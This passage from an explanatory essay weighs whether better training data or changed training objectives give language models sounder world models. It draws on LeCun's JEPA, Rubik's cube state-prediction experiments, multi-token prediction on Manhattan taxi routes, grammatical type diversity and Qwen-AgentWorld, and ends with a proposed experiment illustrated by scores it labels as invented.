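LeCun's second point is about the objective. Someone filming a corner of a room can't know exactly what the next frame will show, because it depends on whether somebody walks in. A model that has to predict every pixel spends effort on details that nothing in the current frame determines. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. An encoder *E* turns the present input *x* and the later input *y* into lists of numbers, and a predictor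 *P* learns to get from the first list to the second. In its simplest form,

loss = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)‖²

The encoder can leave out unpredictable details. Training needs a safeguard, because the encoder could otherwise reduce the loss to zero by giving every input the same summary. Despite its name, JEPA is mainly a change of objective, since both *E* and *P* can be transformers.

Text has a milder version of the pixel problem. A writer might say that a falling glass "shattered" or "smashed", and next-token training penalises a model for failing to predict which word the writer chose. A JEPA-style objective could treat the two as one event, but a language model can already divide its probability between the words. LeCun also accepts that next-word prediction works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, as IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) from a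 talk in Seoul in October.

A new objective of this kind wouldn't separate fact from fiction. If men knocked unconscious wake up unharmed in most thrillers, a model that ignores the wording will learn that outcome just as readily. Training on video doesn't avoid the problem either, since internet video includes action films and cartoons.

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of some set of entities, like the record of the board in a chess program. His examples are errors that models made even though good text was plentiful. ChatGPT called the comedian Harry Shearer British, although Wikipedia gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. It also explained correctly that a queen can't jump over a knight, then tried that move in a game. Removing fiction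 from the training data probably wouldn't have prevented either error.

Those examples date from mid-2025, and newer systems have made Marcus's conclusion that language models never form proper world models outdated. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games whose goal they have to work out by exploring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and that one of their common failures was "True Local Effect, False World Model". In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a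 decade of arguing for symbolic world models, but added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

Marcus also complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they can't tell from its success whether data, objective or architecture made the difference. But the score rose to 99% with test software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The trained model was the same, so some of what looks like a missing world model may just be the result of losing earlier reasoning between requests.

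### The claim that data set the ceiling

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* takes nearly the opposite position, that the diversity of the training data sets a ceiling that no architecture can raise. It means diversity of physical experience, and recommends internet video, images and text as the only source varied and large enough. The claim about architecture is partly circular, because the paper compares systems "at a fixed architecture and compute budget", where architecture can't make a difference. The paper cites as support Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla, which varied model size and the amount of text, but not its diversity.

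LeCun's keynote gives driving as a counterexample. Companies have billions of hours of driving recordings that include the drivers' actions, yet no car can drive itself everywhere, while a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. But most recorded driving is uneventful, so even billions of hours may lack variety and have the same gap as the shortest-path taxi routes, which never showed a driver recovering from a wrong turn.

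The two sides agree that text leaves out much of physical experience, and neither expects better sorting of web text to supply it. They disagree about whether an ordinary training objective would be good enough if the data were good enough. Small controlled experiments can test parts of this question.

### State prediction on Rubik's cubes

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, changed the objective but kept the same transformer. Each training example gave the colours on a scrambled Rubik's cube, then a shortest series of moves that solves it. The standard model learned only to predict the moves. The examples didn't show the cube between moves, so the model had to compute each new position internally.

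A second model learned to predict both the moves and the colour of every square after each move. Its loss at each step was

*L* = *L*(moves) + (1/*N*) Σᵢ (−log *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of coloured squares, 54 on an ordinary cube, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct colour of square *i*. A third model first learned to predict the colours after random moves, then trained on the solutions. The researchers also tried following each kind of training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for solving cubes.

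The table shows the share of ordinary 3×3×3 cubes that each model solved in at most three moves more than the shortest solution.

| What the model learned to predict | 1.8 million cubes | 3.6 million cubes | 1.8 million, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Moves and colours together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

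Doubling the number of cubes raised the standard model's score by 0.3 points, while training it to predict the colours as well raised it by 11. The colour-predicting model was trained on the same cubes and moves as the standard one, so extra examples can't explain the 11-point gain. The figures are averages of five runs, which varied by much less than that gain.

The models trained on colours also had better internal representations of the cube. Linear probes predicted the cube's colours more accurately from these models' activations. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the represented position with a different one, these models more often chose a move that suited the new position, so the models relied more on the representation.

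To test whether a better representation made reinforcement learning more effective, the team trained 41 models for each size of cube, varying how much they were trained to predict colours. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80 on the small 2×2×2 cube but only 0.35 on the ordinary cube. Excluding the models with the lowest probe accuracy raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. The researchers explain why those models behaved unusually, but the correlations for all 41 models are safer to rely on.

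More state prediction isn't always better. When a fixed amount of data was split between predicting the cube's colours and solving the cube, the best share for colours was about an eighth in the longest runs. A larger share left too few examples for learning to solve the cube.

The experiment shows that a better objective can help more than extra data of the same kind, but it doesn't compare the objective with better data. All the solutions were as short as possible, so they contained no mistakes or recoveries, just like the shortest taxi routes. The team didn't train a moves-only model on more varied solutions. The correct colours came from a program that tracks the cube exactly. Web text has no equivalent labels, since nobody has recorded where every object is after each sentence of a novel. Even the best of these models failed on 70% of the cubes.

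### Predicting several turns ahead in Manhattan

The objective in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* needs no answer key. The researchers used the shortest-path taxi routes to train transformers to predict several future turns at once. Small extra layers make the longer-range predictions during training. The researchers remove these layers afterward, leaving an ordinary transformer.

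Two routes that reach the same intersection and are bound for the same destination can continue in the same ways. Training the network to predict further ahead therefore encourages it to represent them alike, as a good map should. But it can also make the network merge places that differ. The researchers trained a tiny model on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. When the model learned to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a link from A to D that never appeared in the data, because C and D both lead to E.

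On an artificial street network, models assigned legal moves a total probability of 99.8% with ordinary training and 98.9% with four-token prediction. If those rates held at every move, a 20-move route would have a 96% chance of being fully legal with ordinary training and an 80% chance with four-token prediction.

To prevent this, the researchers added two terms to the loss. One compares the internal state that the network predicts for a later point with the state it actually reaches after reading the real turns in between. The other compares the predicted state with the network's own vector for the token it is trying to predict. The researchers point out the resemblance to JEPA, which also predicts in an abstract space. On the artificial streets, the probability of a legal move recovered to 99.4%. The results for Manhattan were mixed:

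| Measure | Next turn only | Eight turns ahead | Eight turns ahead, with internal targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position read by probe | 92.6% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Compression | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Distinction precision | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.285 |
| Distinction recall | 0.210 | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| Valid routes with 1% random detours | 69.2% | 71.6% | 73.3% |

The new objective made the model somewhat better at treating two routes to the same place alike, but somewhat worse at telling different places apart. The gains in compression and on detours are each about twice their standard error, so they are probably real but small. The drop in distinction precision is more certain. The researchers say their method preserves or even improves precision, which is true of the version that predicts four turns when it is compared with plain four-turn prediction. Neither version matches the precision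 of ordinary next-turn training.

Changing the training data had a much larger effect for the same map. When Vafa and colleagues replaced shortest paths with random walks, compression rose fivefold and distinction precision nearly tripled, although the random-walk model was also larger and had more training text. The extra objective in Beckmann and colleagues' comparison did improve a random-walk model's knowledge of street connections, so the objective may matter more once the data cover the streets.

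All of this concerns routes through graphs. The researchers suggest that the method would help with stories, code and mathematics, where a model also has to track a changing state, but they haven't tested it on natural language.

### Grammatical variety

Researchers sometimes blame a model's architecture for failures caused by its training data. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) examines one such case, using small transformers that translate English sentences into logical formulas. In one well-known test, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate." The model must then interpret such a phrase as a subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Earlier studies had found that transformers could handle familiar words in new positions but not familiar phrase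 structures, and several concluded that the architecture was poorly suited to the task.

Moisio and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the training sets, which contained many different words but few different structures. They define type diversity as the number of grammatical rules that build a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one rule and "a cat on a mat" from another, so adding a thousand nouns wouldn't increase the type diversity of noun phrases. The team added adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to two existing datasets, and generated more than a hundred variants of a simpler artificial one. Models generalised better when type diversity was higher, and the relationship was equally strong for words and structures. Adding new kinds of noun phrase helped with the pizza test without any change to the transformer.

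Besides type diversity, incidental details such as the order of terms in the logical formulas affected the scores. The finding about type diversity may matter less for large models, because web text already contains sentences of nearly every form. Moisio and colleagues cite a study in which models pretrained on ordinary text had no trouble with the same test. A model can also understand the grammar of "The pizza in the oven burned" without knowing how ovens affect pizza.

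Still, the study weakens any argument that infers a limit of transformers from one narrow dataset. It also gives a reason to filter carefully, because a corpus limited to encyclopedia articles would have little dialogue and few questions or commands, all of which are common in novels.

### Records of actions and their results

A model in pretraining learns only from text, so it can't try an action and see the result, as a child can by pushing a cup off a table. Much of that text describes events without recording which action led to which result. Developers can add records of actions and their results to the training text without replacing the transformer.

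In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to predict how a computer will respond to an action. The data came from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven settings, including command lines, web search and Android phones. Each record alternates actions, such as a typed command or a tap on "Buy Now", with the text the system returned or a text description of the screen. The model writes the next result based on the history and the latest action. In one example, it predicts that a script will run out of memory, which requires working out how much data the script creates.

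The team reports that its model predicted results better than other leading models on a benchmark the team built. Agents that practised inside the model's simulations improved more than agents trained only in real environments. Training a model to predict results also improved its later performance as an agent on seven benchmarks.

These gains don't all come from the data. The first stage was further pretraining on the records, but the second taught the model to reason about the next state. The third also changed the objective, using reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions.

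The records are unusually clean by the standards of web text. A terminal's output is exactly what the computer printed, its source is known, and it includes failures that people rarely write about. But the team had to run machines to generate many of the records, and could not have obtained those by filtering existing web pages. The records also cover only computers, so a model could learn from them what happens when a disk is full, but not what happens when a pan is too hot.

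LeCun's approach also changes the training data. V-JEPA 2, a joint-embedding model, learned from internet video and a small amount of robot data, according to the abstract in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. If it predicts how a robot arm moves better than a language model does, the reason could be the video, the robot data or the objective.

### Faults that better text could repair

Better text should help most where a model lacks examples or can't tell what kind of source it is reading. Other faults may need a different remedy:

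| Fault | Example | Could better text repair it? | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cases | Efficient taxi routes contain no wrong turns | Yes, if someone adds the missing cases | A changed objective helped slightly |
| Unclear provenance | A chapter of a thriller appears in a forum post | Yes, with a label | None of the objectives above supplies the source |
| No results of actions | A page tells readers to run a command but not what it prints | Only with new records | Video, or practice in an environment |
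| Losing track of a state | A chess player tries an illegal move late in a game | Partly, with more long and varied examples | State prediction, or written notes |
| Unsuitable input | The orbit model received positions as unrelated tokens | No | A better encoding of the input |

The entry for losing track of a state is the least certain. The random-walk taxi model usually lost track of its position late in long trips. Long trips were rare in its training data, so poor coverage may partly explain what looked like a weakness of the network.

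Changing the text can also have the same effect as changing the objective. Gupta and colleagues added a separate prediction of the cube's colours. A developer could instead write the colours into the training text after every move, and ordinary next-token prediction would then reward the model for getting them right. This would add 54 colours to the text per move, making it much longer, but the trained model could write out the position as it went along and refer back to it. Chess records could include the board in the same way. An argument that predicting text can't teach a model to track state therefore depends on whether the text includes that state.

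There is less evidence about architecture alone. No experiment in this comparison shows a different kind of network learning a sound world model where a transformer trained on the same data with the same objective fails. In the capacity experiments with invented biographies, GPT-2 stored at most 1.3 times as much as the other standard transformer designs.

### Testing both changes together

To find out whether curation can replace a new objective, researchers need to vary both in one experiment. They would train four models with the same transformer architecture, documents and amount of computation. Two models would get the documents mixed and unlabeled, and two would get them sorted, each labeled with its source and genre. Within each pair, one model would use the standard objective, and the other would also predict internal states several tokens ahead, as in the taxi experiment. The added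 prediction task suits web text because it doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers.

The test questions would be about what happens in unusual physical situations. The scores below are invented to show what different results would look like. The last column, the interaction, is the gain from sorting under the changed objective minus the gain from sorting under the standard one.

| Pattern (invented scores, % correct) | Mixed, standard | Sorted, standard | Mixed, changed | Sorted, changed | Interaction |
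|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curation substitutes for the new objective | 60 | 70 | 70 | 71 | −9 |
| Curation adds to it | 60 | 70 | 68 | 78 | 0 |
| Curation depends on it | 60 | 61 | 63 | 75 | +11 |
| Only the objective matters | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

In the first pattern, either change brings nearly the whole benefit, so a developer should choose the cheaper one. This would support the claim that sorting text makes a new objective unnecessary. In the second, both changes are worth paying for. In the third, sorting brings almost no benefit until the objective changes, so a developer who tested it only on a standard model would wrongly reject it. Critics of text prediction would expect the last pattern. If sorting gave the whole benefit and the objective none, the scores would be 60, 70, 60 and 70.

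If so many questions are too hard for all four models that none can score much above 71%, two changes whose effects really add together will look like substitutes. The choice of measurement scale can also mislead. Suppose the first model makes errors on 40% of questions, sorting halves the errors and the new objective removes a quarter of them. With both changes, the error rate is 15%. The interaction is −5 percentage points, which suggests partial substitution, yet each change removes the same proportion of errors with or without the other. The researchers should choose the measurement scale before they see the results.

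An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference, because it combines the noise from four models. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, five runs of each model give the interaction a standard error of about 0.9 points. Halving this would take 20 runs of each model, or 80 in all.

The researchers would also need a control for the extra objective. In earlier experiments, blank tokens gave some of the benefit of labels, so an extra prediction task might help for reasons unrelated to world models. They could train a fifth model to predict internal states taken from a different document. If it improved as much as the models with the real targets, the content of those targets wouldn't explain the improvement.

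It would be best to report separate scores for at least two kinds of question: those about subjects that fiction gets wrong, such as head injuries, and those about where an object is after someone has moved it six times. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both scores start at 50%, sorting raises only the first to 70%, and the new objective raises only the second to 70%. The average would be 50% with neither change, 60% with either one and 70% with both, which would hide the fact that each change improved only one kind of score. A developer whose users mainly ask medical questions would have no reason to pay for the new objective.
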